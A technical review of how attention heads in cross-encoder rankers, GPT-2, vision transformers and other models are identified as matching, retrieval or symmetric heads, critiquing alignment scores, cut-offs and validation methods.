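The evidence for semantic matching is also less direct. A head counts as semantic if it concentrates on different tokens in relevant documents, but these could be plurals, other spellings or words that merely occur together. Vast and colleagues acknowledge that comparing raw tokens underestimates word-based matching.

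The patterns were similar in and out of domain. With hard negatives, the differences shrank in all three models. The strongest heads in MiniLM and MonoBERT-base still stood out, but heads 11,13 and 15,13 in MonoBERT-large did not. Vast and colleagues conclude that shared words mislead these two heads. But a same-token head should respond to shared words whether or not the document answers the query, so the smaller difference is not an error by the head.

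Attention between the search query and document doesn't always indicate a match. In MiniLM, heads 3,8 and 9,9 attended more strongly between the two when the document was not relevant, and they didn't focus on identical tokens. Vast and colleagues think these heads detect signs that a document is not relevant.

They also ranked heads by importance with a gradient-based method, which estimates how much each head contributes to scoring a relevant document above a non-relevant one. The attention analysis had highlighted six of the ten most important heads in MiniLM, four of the ten in MonoBERT-base and five of the ten in MonoBERT-large. These counts slightly overstate the role of matching, because two of the four in MonoBERT-base, heads 9,11 and 10,3, attend more from the document to the search query when the document is not relevant.

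### A causal test of MiniLM's matching heads

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, examined the same MiniLM model using path patching. They ran the model on a document and on a slightly changed version. For example, they added a second "Quebec" to "Quebec is a small city in Canada", or "Toronto" to test the effect of a related word. They then copied one head's output from the second run into the first, let only a chosen later component receive it, and measured the change in the relevance score.

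They identified 13 matching heads in layers 0 to 8. The attention weights of these heads had an average correlation of 0.50 with the similarity of the tokens' embeddings, compared with 0.13 for other heads. The 13 include eight of the ten MiniLM heads that Vast and colleagues rank as most important, among them 4,9 and 7,9. This agreement is good evidence that these eight are matching heads, because the two groups used different methods.

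When Lu and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 13 heads with their averages, the mean relevance score of documents with an extra search term fell from 5.1 to −4.4. For documents with an extra related word, it fell from −2.0 to −4.6. This experiment shows that the heads matter as a group, but it doesn't measure what each one contributes. A comparison with 13 other heads would help show how much of the drop is specific to matching.

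The matching heads in this study respond to both identical and related words. Head 4,9, for instance, attends strongly to duplicate tokens and mildly to similar ones. Same-token and semantic matching therefore differ partly in degree.

Lu and colleagues also traced the inputs of heads (2,1), (4,9) and (7,9). The token embeddings had the largest direct influence, while earlier attention and feed-forward layers had very little. So even a head in layer 7 can match tokens mainly by their original identity.

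As a further test, they built a simple linear formula from two inputs: the attention that search-query tokens give to the document in the 13 heads, and a direction in the embeddings that reflects how rare each word is. Its predictions correlated at 0.82 with MiniLM's relevance scores on their first test set, compared with 0.42 for BM25.

### Blocking attention between texts

Instead of removing individual heads, Vast and colleagues blocked attention between whole parts of the input. They measured the effect with nDCG@10, which rates the first ten results and equals 1 for a perfect order. The 2025 paper gives these results for MonoBERT:

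| blocked attention | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.81 |
| from search query to document | 0.80 |
| from document to search query | 0.79 |
| from search query to itself | 0.78 |
| from document to itself | 0.67 |
| from search query to all tokens | 0.66 |
| from document to all tokens | 0.62 |
| from classification token to all tokens | 0.48 |

A random order scores 0.48. Blocking attention between the two texts in just one direction had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because the model could still compare them in the other direction.

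The 2026 study also blocked all attention within and between the search query and the document. On in-domain data, ranking performance in all three models fell to or below that of a random order, but both MonoBERT models kept some of their performance on out-of-domain data. Blocking all this attention also prevents the models from using context within each text, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of matching alone.

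Blocking only attention within the document began to reduce performance once the block extended to about layer 7 in MiniLM, layer 9 in MonoBERT-large, and an earlier layer in MonoBERT-base. Context therefore seems to matter little in the first few layers, which is consistent with early heads matching tokens and later heads matching meanings.

The blocking method also leaks information because it sets attention weights to zero after the softmax, when the blocked tokens have already influenced the remaining weights. When Vast and colleagues allowed MiniLM's classification token to receive information only from itself in every layer, the model kept about 80% of its original performance. A small drop in performance after blocking a connection is therefore weak evidence that the connection is unimportant.

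A large drop can be misleading too, because a trained model may depend on a connection that it could have learned to do without. *MICE* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, trained cross-encoders to rank documents with some connections already masked. None of the four masks lowered MiniLM's nDCG@10 by more than 2 points out of 100 in any reported result. *MICE* also cites an earlier model that remained effective when trained without attention from the search query to the document.

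### A two-part test of the weights

To explain how matching heads work, Vast and colleagues apply their three-part split of the running vector to search-query token i and document token j:

E_i = q̄ + x_i + a_i

E_j = d̄ + y_j + b_j

Here q̄ and d̄ are the average vectors for search queries and documents, x_i and y_j contain the tokens' own content, and a_i and b_j are remainders. Multiplying out the attention score gives nine terms, of which they keep two:

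E_i^T W_QK E_j = q̄^T W_QK d̄ + x_i^T W_QK y_j + ε

The first term is the same for every pair of search-query and document tokens, so it can raise attention to the document as a whole, while the second depends on content and can favour particular words. The other seven terms make up ε.

This leads to two conditions for a matching head:

1. The head favours the other text over the attending token's own text. Vast and colleagues test whether q̄^T W_QK d̄ − d̄^T W_QK d̄ is positive.
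2. The head favours similar content. They measure this with the alignment score.

A small example shows why alignment isn't enough. Let the first entry of each running vector be 1 for the search query and −1 for the document, and let the other two entries represent two different words. The attending token is the first word in the search query, (1, 1, 0). It gives these scores under two diagonal query-key matrices:

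| key token | vector | diagonal 2, 3, 3 | diagonal −2, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| itself | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| same word in the document | (−1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| other word in the search query | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| other word in the document | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | 2 |

The first matrix has a normalised alignment of 1, but the token scores highest with itself, and it scores higher with an unrelated word in its own text than with its copy in the document. With the second matrix, the token scores highest with its copy, although the normalised alignment is only 0.5. This matrix's negative entry gives higher scores to tokens in the other text, and its positive entries give higher scores to the same word.

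The same conflict arises in general. Adding a search-query token's average preference for the document to a document token's average preference for the search query gives

−(q̄ − d̄)^T W_QK (q̄ − d̄)

To favour the other text in both directions, a head must therefore give q̄ − d̄ a negative score with itself. A head with a normalised alignment of exactly 1 can't do this, because its matrix never gives a vector a negative self-score. The best head for matching across texts should have high alignment for word content and negative alignment along the direction that separates the texts.

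### Which comparison affects attention

Because the softmax only compares keys for the same attending token, the first condition should hold the query side fixed. With the query on the left, this allows two comparisons:

- For a search-query token, q̄^T W_QK d̄ − q̄^T W_QK q̄ compares the document with the search query.
- For a document token, d̄^T W_QK q̄ − d̄^T W_QK d̄ compares the search query with the document.

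The 2026 study puts the query on the left, but its condition, q̄^T W_QK d̄ − d̄^T W_QK d̄, is neither of these. Both terms have the document average as the key, and only the attending token changes. Suppose the scores between the averages are:

| attending token | search query as key | document as key |
|---|---|---|
| search query | 5 | 3 |
| document | 0 | 1 |

The condition gives 3 − 1 = 2, which suggests that the head favours attention between the texts. But the head favours attention within each text, since the search query scores 5 with itself and 3 with the document, and the document scores 1 with itself and 0 with the search query.

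The 2025 paper defines its matrix as W_K^T W_Q, with the key on the left. Under that definition, the same expression compares the search query and the document as keys for an attending document token, which is the second valid comparison. But the paper also describes the corresponding product as the score of a search-query token attending to a document token, which would require the opposite order.

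If W_QK is symmetric, the order doesn't matter, and the 2026 condition gives the correct comparison for document tokens. The attention results are compatible with symmetry. Heads that attended more from the search query to a relevant document also attended more from the document to the query, and the two changes were almost linearly related. But the softmax normalizes each direction separately, so these results don't test symmetry directly.

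Even with the right order, the condition doesn't test whether search-query tokens favour the document over their own text, because it leaves out q̄^T W_QK q̄. The 2025 paper's claim that matching heads favour attention between texts over attention within either one requires both comparisons.

### The missing terms and the size of the weights

The argument also depends on ε being small, which doesn't follow from the way the vectors are split. The 2025 paper assumes it, and the 2026 study presents it only as a hope for matching heads.

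For example, ε includes q̄^T W_QK y_j, the score between the average search-query vector and the content of a document token. This term could make every search-query token attend to the same rare word, whether or not they match. Even if such terms average out across a document, they can still affect attention, because the softmax depends on each token's score. If q̄ is much longer than the content vectors, this term could easily be larger than x_i^T W_QK y_j, the term the test keeps. Kamoda and colleagues found that a similar preference for certain key tokens had a substantial effect on attention in GPT-2's first layer.

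Another missing term, x_i^T W_QK d̄, is the same for every document token, so it can't affect which document token receives the most attention. It can, however, affect how much attention goes to the document instead of the search query. The remainders a_i and b_j may also contain position information, which matters if a head attends more to nearby tokens. BERT's query biases also make some keys score higher than others, an effect that W_QK leaves out.

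Vast and colleagues test their explanation indirectly, with a scatter plot of heads. One could check the assumption more directly by calculating all nine terms for real token pairs.

The segment difference and the alignment score both depend on the size of the weights. A head can therefore lie far towards the upper right because its weights are large, and raw positions are not comparable between models. Dividing both values by the sum of the singular values would remove this effect.

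The complete test also requires running the model, because q̄ and d̄ are averages over real search queries and documents.

### Where the matching heads fall

Each point in the scatter plot is one head. One axis is the segment difference from the first condition, and the other is the alignment score. The colour shows how much the head's maximum attention rises when a relevant document replaces a random one. Under the two conditions, matching heads should lie in the upper right, where both values are high.

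In both papers, Vast and colleagues report that the heads they had identified from attention tended to favour attention between texts and to have more closely aligned singular vectors. In the 2026 study, they colour the heads by attention results from MiniLM and MonoBERT-large and conclude that the two conditions explain most of these heads. They add that not all of the heads fall in the upper right of the plot and that the explanation needs more work.

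This moderately supports the alignment score, because the attention measures and the score come from different information. But Vast and colleagues judge the plots by eye. They don't draw a border around the upper-right region or count the heads inside it, so it is unclear what proportion of matching heads the test misses and what proportion of heads in the region don't match tokens.

The plot also can't distinguish same-token heads from semantic ones. A head with a high alignment score favours tokens with similar running vectors, whether the tokens are identical or context has given different tokens related meanings.

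## Thresholds for sorting heads into classes

A scatter plot can show that matching heads tend to have high alignment scores, but listing those heads requires a cut-off. When Yamagiwa and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, the top three heads had much higher duplicate-token scores than the rest, so any cut-off in the gap below them selects the same three heads. But the scores for previous-token and induction heads decline gradually, so a small change in the cut-off can change the list. Yamagiwa and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring heads of each type instead of setting a numerical cut-off.

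### Four kinds of cut-off

Zero is a natural threshold for some scores. If token vectors vary equally in all directions, a normalised alignment of zero means that a token scores no higher on average with itself than with an unrelated token. Adhikari interprets the sign of the eigenvalue ratio in a similar way. In the cross-encoder studies, Vast and colleagues expect the segment difference to be above zero in heads that match tokens across texts.

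The raw alignment score and normalised alignment always have the same sign, so a cut-off at zero doesn't depend on the size of the weights, whereas any other cut-off on the raw score does. But a cut-off at zero leaves no neutral class. It puts Adhikari's two heads, which have ratios of −0.06 and −0.65, in the same class, although Adhikari describes the first as relatively neutral.

A cut-off based on a **random baseline** tests whether a score could have arisen by chance. Setting it requires the spread of the random scores as well as their average. For example, O'Desky measures the share of each query-key matrix's squared size that belongs to its symmetric part. The average share for random weights is 1/2 + 1/(2d), or 0.5007 for GPT-2 small. Most trained heads lie above this average, but so would roughly half of all random heads. A high percentile of the random scores is a better cut-off,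 though one or two of 144 random heads would exceed even the 99th percentile.

**A percentile or top-k rule** selects a fixed share or number of heads, which suits experiments that compare groups of equal size. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, rank heads by how strongly they use the relevant passage to push a model towards the correct answer, then disable up to 50 of the highest-ranked heads. But a top-k rule always selects k heads, even in an untrained model, and a head can lose its label because another head's score has risen.

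**A fitted cut-off.** Here, researchers start with heads whose behaviour they know and choose the value that best separates them. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, does something similar for induction heads, using attention weights instead of W_QK:

selectivity = attention to the target positions / (1 / (T − k))

T is the number of tokens in the context, and k is the number of target positions. For induction, the target is the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token. In Pythia 410M, disabling every head with a selectivity of at least 50 reduced performance on an induction test to zero, so Xu adopted 50 as the cut-off. With T = 256 and k = 1, this corresponds to an attention weight of about 0.2. With T = 50 and k = 1, no head could reach the cut-off, so whether a head qualifies also depends on the length of the text.

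Published methods differ in how much support they give for their cut-offs:

| source | what it measures | cut-off | justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari | eigenvalue ratio | interpreted by sign | meaning of zero |
| Vast and colleagues | segment difference and alignment score | zero for the segment difference, no numerical line for alignment | visual comparison with attention results |
| McDougall and colleagues | token-match rate | no numerical line | head 10,7 reached 95.72% |
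| Yamagiwa and colleagues | attention on repeated tokens | ten highest per type, no numerical line | inspection of attention patterns |
| Song and colleagues | previous-token and induction scores | ten highest per type | comparison with random pairs of heads |
| O'Desky | imbalance between positive and negative eigenvalues | 1/50 | none given with the definition |
| *Autonomy-of-Heads* | effective rank | usually the lowest half of each layer | set by hand, then varied |
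| Xu | selectivity | 30 for a class label, 50 for induction circuits, 100 for previous-token circuits | 50 came from one model, with checks on three others |
| Gema and colleagues | contribution to the correct answer | top k, up to 50 | effect of disabling the heads |

None of these methods has a validated numerical cut-off for normalised alignment.

### An example with 144 heads

For GPT-2 small, the random baseline for normalised alignment has a standard deviation of about 0.0045. A value of 0.05 is 11 standard deviations above chance, but it is weak evidence of how well the head finds matching tokens.

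The rough calculation used for the alignment score gives a better idea. It assumes equal singular values, token vectors that vary equally in all directions, and normally distributed scores. Under these assumptions, the average matching token would do as follows:

| normalised alignment | average advantage, in standard deviations | chance of outscoring one unrelated token | chance of outscoring 100 unrelated tokens |
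|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 66% | practically zero |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | more than 99.99% | 99.7% |

A head at 0.05 has learned something about similarity, but other tokens would usually outweigh the match, while at 0.5 the match would nearly always outweigh them.

The next table uses **invented values** to show how the cut-off changes the list. Suppose that ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads pass an attention test for matching:

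| cut-off for normalised alignment | heads above it | heads above it that pass the test | matching heads missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 94 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

At a cut-off of 0.05, nearly all of the 80 heads would have scores far outside the random range, but only nine would be matching heads by the attention test. Raising the cut-off to 0.2 removes 51 false positives and one matching head. At 0.5, the list is mostly correct but misses half of the matching heads.

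Overall accuracy would be misleading here because so few heads are matching heads. The cut-off of 0.2 gives 22 wrong labels, while labelling no heads as matching gives only ten. It is better to report precision, the share of heads labelled as matching that pass the test, and recall, the share of matching heads that get the label.

O'Desky's cut-off of 1/50 applies to a different measure. For a head with a single mode, it amounts to calling the head balanced if its normalised alignment is between about −0.1 and 0.1. The conversion isn't exact for heads with many modes. In the real GPT-2 small, O'Desky's rule classifies 53 heads as leaning positive, 49 as balanced and 42 as leaning negative.

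### Effective rank and Autonomy-of-Heads

Some classifiers ignore the angle between query and key directions and use only the singular values. *Autonomy-of-Heads* measures how evenly a head's strength is spread across its modes:

p_k = s_k / Σ_j s_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

The effective rank is 1 if a head has a single mode and d_head if all d_head modes are equally strong. The toy matrix M has singular values in a ratio of 3 to 1, so p_1 = 0.75 and p_2 = 0.25. Its effective rank is about 1.75.

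The method is meant to save memory. A language model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes up a lot of space in long texts. Retrieval heads need this information because they search the whole context, but streaming heads attend mainly to the first and most recent tokens and don't need most of it.

*Autonomy-of-Heads* assigns these labels in three steps:

1. Compute the effective rank of each head's query-key matrix.
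2. Average the results for query heads that share the same keys, because they also share storage.
3. Within each layer, label the groups with the lowest effective rank as retrieval heads and the rest as streaming heads.

In the main experiments, half of the groups in each layer are retrieval heads and the other half are streaming heads, which keep only the first 128 and last 256 tokens. The researchers chose this split by hand and acknowledge that different layers might need different splits. Because the ranking is separate for each layer, a retrieval head in one layer can have a higher effective rank than a streaming head in another.

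The researchers tested the labels on LongBench, a set of 21 tasks with long texts. They also tried a random half of the heads and the half with the highest effective rank:

| heads that keep the whole context | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 39.10 | 48.65 | 37.94 |
| half with the lowest effective rank | 38.78 | 47.55 | 34.95 |
| random half | 29.53 | 30.89 | 25.57 |
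| half with the highest effective rank | 21.45 | 23.31 | 23.52 |

These controls are good evidence that effective rank identifies heads that need distant tokens. In another test, Llama had to find a passkey hidden in a context of about 32,000 tokens. Accuracy collapsed quickly when low-rank heads lost access to distant tokens, but restricting high-rank heads had little effect.

Whether concentration explains the result is less clear. The researchers also ranked Llama's heads by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Stable rank also measures concentration, but ranking by it scored only 32.46 on LongBench, slightly above random selection, while ranking by the overall size of the matrix scored 40.05. Stable rank depends heavily on the strongest mode, so the advantage of effective rank may come from the many weaker ones.

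On Qasper, a LongBench task, Llama scored 43.86 with 25% streaming heads, 43.34 with 50%, 39.20 with 75% and 13.53 with 100%. Performance declines slowly at first and then steeply. The 50% setting is a compromise between quality and memory, and the results don't show that half of all heads are retrieval heads.

A test also has to be sensitive to wrong labels. On MMLU, a set of short knowledge questions, accuracy stayed at about 60% even when every head was a streaming head. The 384 tokens that streaming heads keep are probably enough for most of these questions, so MMLU can't distinguish good labels from bad ones.

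### Classes based on the whole spectrum

Spectral taxonomies of query-key circuits group heads by the full distribution of their singular values. One version squares a head's singular values, divides them by their average and counts how many fall into each of 24 bins. K-means clustering then sorts heads with similar counts into six classes. The average distribution in each class resembles a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter and a scale parameter.

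These classes have numbers instead of functional names, and it is an open question whether they correspond to different behaviours. K-means returns six classes when it is set to find six, whether or not the heads form six natural groups. Only one of the two gamma parameters is free, because their product is the mean of the distribution, which is 1 after the division.

O'Desky fitted gamma, lognormal and Weibull distributions to related spectra, the eigenvalue magnitudes of query-key matrices. All three fitted about equally well, so the gamma curve isn't a unique fit there either.

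A fixed cut-off for concentration may not transfer between models. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post marked as work in progress, finds that most GPT-2 heads spread their strength across modes almost as evenly as random matrices do. Larger models tend to have more concentrated spectra, so a cut-off that selects a few unusual heads in GPT-2 could select most heads in a larger model. A top-k rule could also separate GPT-2 heads that barely differ.

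### Why concentration doesn't imply matching

The singular values contain no information about the angles between query and key directions. Reversing every key direction leaves the singular values unchanged but reverses the sign of the alignment score. All combinations in this table are possible for a head with 64 dimensions:

| modes | query and key directions | effective rank | normalised alignment |
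|---|---|---|---|
| one | identical | 1 | 1 |
| one | at right angles | 1 | 0 |
| one | opposite | 1 | −1 |
| 64 equally strong | identical in each mode | 64 | 1 |
| 64 equally strong | at right angles in each mode | 64 | 0 |

The fourth head would be good at same-token matching, since it compares tokens along 64 dimensions. But *Autonomy-of-Heads* would probably label it a streaming head because it has the highest possible effective rank. The head in the second row would be a retrieval head by the same rule, although it gives a token no advantage for matching itself.

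GPT-2 small shows hints of this pattern. Its duplicate-token head 3,0 uses a broad set of modes, while its previous-token head 4,11 mainly uses one. This evidence is indirect because the modes a head uses also depend on the tokens it receives.

Retrieval is also broader than matching. For a model to answer a question about a long document, a head may need to attend to the answer, which often doesn't appear in the question. The LongBench results therefore support the distinction between retrieval and streaming heads, but they don't test whether retrieval heads prefer identical or similar tokens.

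For the same reason, a head could have exactly the singular values of a random matrix and still not be random, because its query and key directions could be identical in every mode. The blog post describes head 7,6 of GPT-2 as close to the random baseline and says that the attention geometry of such heads is consistent with random initialisation, but singular values alone can't show that.

### Checking a cut-off

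Checking a cut-off for alignment requires labels from a separate test of behaviour, such as attention to repeated tokens. Comparing the average for MiniLM's matching heads with the average for its other heads, as Lu and colleagues did, isn't enough, because averages don't show how many heads a cut-off would misclassify.

The next step is to choose the cut-off on some heads and measure precision and recall on others. GPT-2 small has too few positive examples for this. Only three of its heads stand out for their duplicate-token scores in the tests by Yamagiwa and colleagues. Even if there were ten matching heads and the cut-off identified eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall would be roughly 44% to 97%.

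It is therefore better to combine many models and hold out whole models for testing. Retraining the same model with a different random seed also helps. Xu trained a small language model six times on a task that required recalling a code word, and each version used different heads. Knowing which heads mattered in one version would not show which mattered in the next, so a rule based on scores has to work without that information.

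Xu also tested the cut-off of 50 on three models that had played no part in choosing it:

| model | performance before disabling heads | cut-off that best captured the effect | share of the effect captured at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 10 to 30 | 94% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 100 or higher | 95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 30 to 50 | 100% |

The cut-off transferred well by this measure, although the best value differed between models. But the models performed poorly on the test to begin with. If the percentages refer to the 2,000 sequences in Xu's standard induction test, OLMo 1B got only about 20 right, so a few answers could change the result noticeably.

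For a first screening, Xu recommends a much lower cut-off of 2, which is above the 99th percentile of selectivity for randomly chosen target positions in every model tested. It leaves 21% to 38% of heads for closer study and keeps every head with a selectivity of at least 10. Alignment could also be used for screening, with a low cut-off to find candidates and an attention test to identify the matching heads among them.

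A conclusion about matching heads should also hold across a reasonable range of cut-offs. If matching heads appear mainly in early layers with a cut-off of 0.2 but mainly in late layers with a cut-off of 0.3, their apparent location depends on the choice of cut-off.

Disabling the selected heads tests whether they matter to the model. Xu compares this with disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers, since some layers matter more than others. Gema and colleagues tested their rankings on 800 held-out questions whose answers required understanding a passage instead of copying from it. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top five heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.321, and disabling the top 50 lowered it to zero. With random heads, the score never fell below 0.358. Disabling the selected heads had little effect on simple arithmetic or recall of memorised facts, so the heads weren't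 important for every task.

Such an experiment tests the heads as a group and doesn't check each head's label. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by a separate causal test, the new top ten shared only two heads with their original top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

It also tests more than matching. Gema and colleagues give the example of two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki", a person mentioned in the same passage. One writes information that supports "Yuki", while the other attends more strongly but writes nothing useful for the answer. W_QK determines only where a head attends, so a correctly labelled matching head can have no effect on the answer. Its label should therefore depend on its attention to matching tokens.

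## Alignment across layers and models

In 2024, Pan and colleagues measured normalised alignment in every layer of 16 vision transformers. Alignment was high in the early layers and fell with depth, reaching zero in the middle layers of some models. For language models, the broadest evidence is on symmetry, a related property that can't replace alignment because it has no sign.

### From the first layer to the last

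The 16 models belong to six families that researchers introduced between 2021 and 2023. In several of them, alignment rose again in the last few layers:

| family | training | last few layers |
|---|---|---|
| original ViT | image classification | no late rise, except in the "huge" versions |
| DeiT | classification with the help of a teacher model | rise |
| CLIP | jointly with a text encoder | no late rise |
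| DINO | self-supervised (no labels) | rise |
| SimMIM | self-supervised, fills in masked patches | rise, which disappears after training on classification |
| I-JEPA | self-supervised, predicts hidden representations | no late rise |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the last layers differ because they are closest to the training target. Reconstructing missing patches requires tokens to be consistent with each other, which favours attention to similar tokens, whereas classification requires combining evidence from different parts of a scene.

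SimMIM is the best evidence for this because its two versions share an architecture and a starting point, and only the one trained further on classification lacks the late rise. I-JEPA fits less well, since it is self-supervised but has no late rise. Pan and colleagues point out that its representations work unusually well for classification. They also measured its predictor, a separate transformer used during training, and found high alignment throughout. But they came up with this explanation after seeing the curves, and it doesn't account for the huge ViTs.

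### Two checks on images

Alignment depends only on the weights, so Pan and colleagues also measured where tokens attend in real images, using the Odd-One-Out dataset. Each of its 2,001 images has a group of similar objects (the distractors) and one object that differs (the target). In each image, they chose one token on the target and one on a distractor, and measured how much of each token's attention went to the target, the distractors and the background.

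In most models, tokens in early layers attended mainly to their own kind of object. In deeper layers, they attended more to the background or to the other kind of object. SimMIM before classification training was again an exception, as its tokens attended more to their own kind of object in later layers.

These shares don't account for area. If the background fills most of an image, a head that spreads its attention evenly will give most of it to the background. Part of the change with depth could therefore come from more diffuse attention rather than a preference for dissimilar tokens.

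The other check used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every object is labeled. For each singular mode, Pan and colleagues took the five images that produced the strongest attention. They found the object that responded most strongly to the query direction, relative to its area, and did the same for the key direction. The two directions picked out the same object more often in early layers than in late ones, although the models varied considerably.

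Two tokens can belong to the same object without being similar. In DINO, the first mode of head 4 in layer 6 links animal faces on the query side to eyes, noses and mouths on the key side. Both sides lie on the same animal but the query and key directions differ, so the ADE20K test would count this as attention within an object, while the alignment score would not count it as matching.

### What similar and dissimilar modes connect

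Modes with high cosine similarity respond to nearly the same image regions on the query and key sides. In early layers, these regions are usually patches with a particular colour or texture, or sometimes at a particular position. Later layers also have modes for whole objects and their parts.

Pan and colleagues give several examples of modes in DINO whose two sides differ:

| layer, head and mode | query side | key side |
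|---|---|---|
| layer 7, head 7, mode 9 | lower part of a car | upper part and wheels |
| layer 8, head 9, mode 2 | fish and other things held in a hand | the person |
| layer 10, head 10, mode 1 | background | food |

They suggest that such links add context. For example, a fish token that attends to a person token could pick up the information that someone is holding the fish. They chose these examples from the images with the strongest responses, so the examples show what a mode can connect but not how often it does so in ordinary images.

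Part of the early alignment may also reflect anisotropy, the tendency of all token vectors to point partly the same way. If random tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.3, an alignment of 0.4 is only 0.1 above the baseline, and an alignment of zero is below it. Measured against such a baseline, the preference for similar tokens was weaker but still changed with depth.

Alignment can also come from matching positions instead of content. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two by splitting each token's running vector into three parts:

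1. the average over all images and positions
2. the average at the token's position, minus the overall average
3. the remainder, which depends on the image and which the paper calls content

The method then measures how strongly each part contributes to each singular mode. The researchers applied it to a supervised ViT and to DINOv2, a successor to DINO, using 5,000 images. Content-content interactions contributed most in both models, followed by content-position interactions. Different heads specialised in different combinations.

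A simple classifier recovered a token's position almost perfectly from the full vectors in early layers, but did no better than chance using only the content part. This supports the split between content and position, although a more complex classifier might still find some positional information in the content part.

Content dominates, so position alone is less likely to explain the alignment of early layers. But the result doesn't replicate the earlier curve, because a mode can link one kind of content to a dissimilar kind, such as faces to eyes.

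### Symmetry has no sign

In the language models that O'Desky studied, 76% to 99% of heads were more symmetric than the random average, depending on the model. To see why this isn't evidence of matching, one can write the symmetry score in terms of a trace:

symmetry score = trace(W_QK²) / ‖W_QK‖²

For the toy matrix M, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the trace of M² is 9 + 25 = 34 and the squared entries add up to 50. The symmetry score is therefore 34/50 = 0.68.

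The formula for the symmetry score contains the square of W_QK, so reversing the sign of every entry doesn't change the score. The identity matrix and its negative therefore have the same symmetry score, even though their alignments are opposite.

For a single mode, normalised alignment is the cosine between the query and key directions, and the symmetry score is the square of that cosine. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) derives the same relationship for multi-layer perceptrons and notes that squaring removes the polarity. With several modes, the symmetry score also includes products between the query direction of one mode and the key direction of another. A symmetric head can therefore link two different features, each to the other.

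For example, let f and e be perpendicular directions that represent faces and eyes, and let

W_QK = f e^T + e f^T

Faces attend to eyes, and eyes attend to faces. The matrix is perfectly symmetric, but its trace is zero because neither feature matches itself.

### Head types in fourteen language models

O'Desky's measurements, from September 2026, cover 9,512 heads in fourteen language models that predict the next token. The models are four GPT-2 models, six OPT models from Meta, two BLOOM models, a small Pythia model and Mistral Small 24B. For the two models with rotary position encoding, Pythia and Mistral, O'Desky used the query-key matrix for distance zero.

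The symmetric part of each matrix has equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, as the theorem on eigenvalue signs requires. When O'Desky plotted the nonzero eigenvalues, they typically formed two peaks, one on each side of zero. In 5.8% of heads, at least one of the fitted peaks was at zero.

Random heads also have two peaks, so two peaks aren't evidence of learning. In a random head, the query and key directions of each mode are almost perpendicular, so a mode of strength s contributes eigenvalues of about s/2 and −s/2. The two peaks are therefore mirror images of each other. Training can make one side larger than the other.

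To classify heads, O'Desky sorts the positive eigenvalues from largest to smallest, does the same with the magnitudes of the negative ones, and subtracts the second list from the first. Let c be the sum of the squared positive differences and d the sum of the squared negative differences, both divided by the sum of all squared eigenvalues. A head is balanced if c + d is at most 1/50. Otherwise, it leans positive if c is larger than d, and negative if not.

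The following invented heads show how the rule works:

| positive eigenvalues | magnitudes of negative eigenvalues | c | d | type | trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 3, 2 | 0.20 | 0 | leaning positive | 5 |
| 6, 4 | 5.4, 3.6 | 0.006 | 0 | balanced | 1 |
| 3, 2 | 6, 4 | 0 | 0.20 | leaning negative | −5 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 3, 3, 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | leaning positive | −1 |

In the last row, the head leans positive even though its trace is negative. The rule squares the differences, so the one large positive difference outweighs the three smaller negative ones.

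Such conflicts are probably uncommon, because the two lists are nearly proportional in most real heads. O'Desky multiplied the positive list by the best-fitting size ratio and compared it with the negative list. The relative error had a median of 0.13 and was between 0.05 and 0.33 for 80% of heads.

If the lists are exactly proportional, a head is balanced when the smaller list is at least 82% as large as the other. The trace is then at most about a tenth of the summed eigenvalue magnitudes. That sum can't exceed the sum of the singular values of W_QK, so the range of about −0.1 to 0.1 for balanced single-mode heads applies here too. A balanced head can therefore still have an alignment far outside the random range.

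The proportions of the three types vary widely between O'Desky's models. This table rounds them to whole percentages and starts with the models that lean positive most often:

| model | leaning positive | balanced | leaning negative | number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 79% | 17% | 4% | 144 |
| OPT 350M | 79% | 21% | under 1% | 384 |
| OPT 6.7B | 79% | 16% | 5% | 1,024 |
| OPT 13B | 76% | 6% | 18% | 1,600 |
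| OPT 1.3B | 72% | 18% | 10% | 768 |
| OPT 2.7B | 71% | 15% | 14% | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64% | 23% | 13% | 720 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54% | 29% | 17% | 384 |
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 34% | 29% | 144 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 37% | 54% | 9% | 1,280 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 35% | 26% | 39% | 72 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30% | 50% | 20% | 960 |
| BLOOM 7B | 23% | 55% | 22% | 960 |
| Pythia 70M | 19% | 50% | 31% | 48 |

Overall, 57.4% of the heads lean positive, but this figure is misleading because just over half of the heads come from OPT models. About 75% of the OPT heads lean positive. In the other models, 38% of the heads lean positive, 45% are balanced and 17% lean negative.

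Size doesn't have a consistent effect either. The positive share rises with size among the GPT-2 models, but it is high in OPT models of every size and slightly lower in the larger BLOOM model than in the smaller one.

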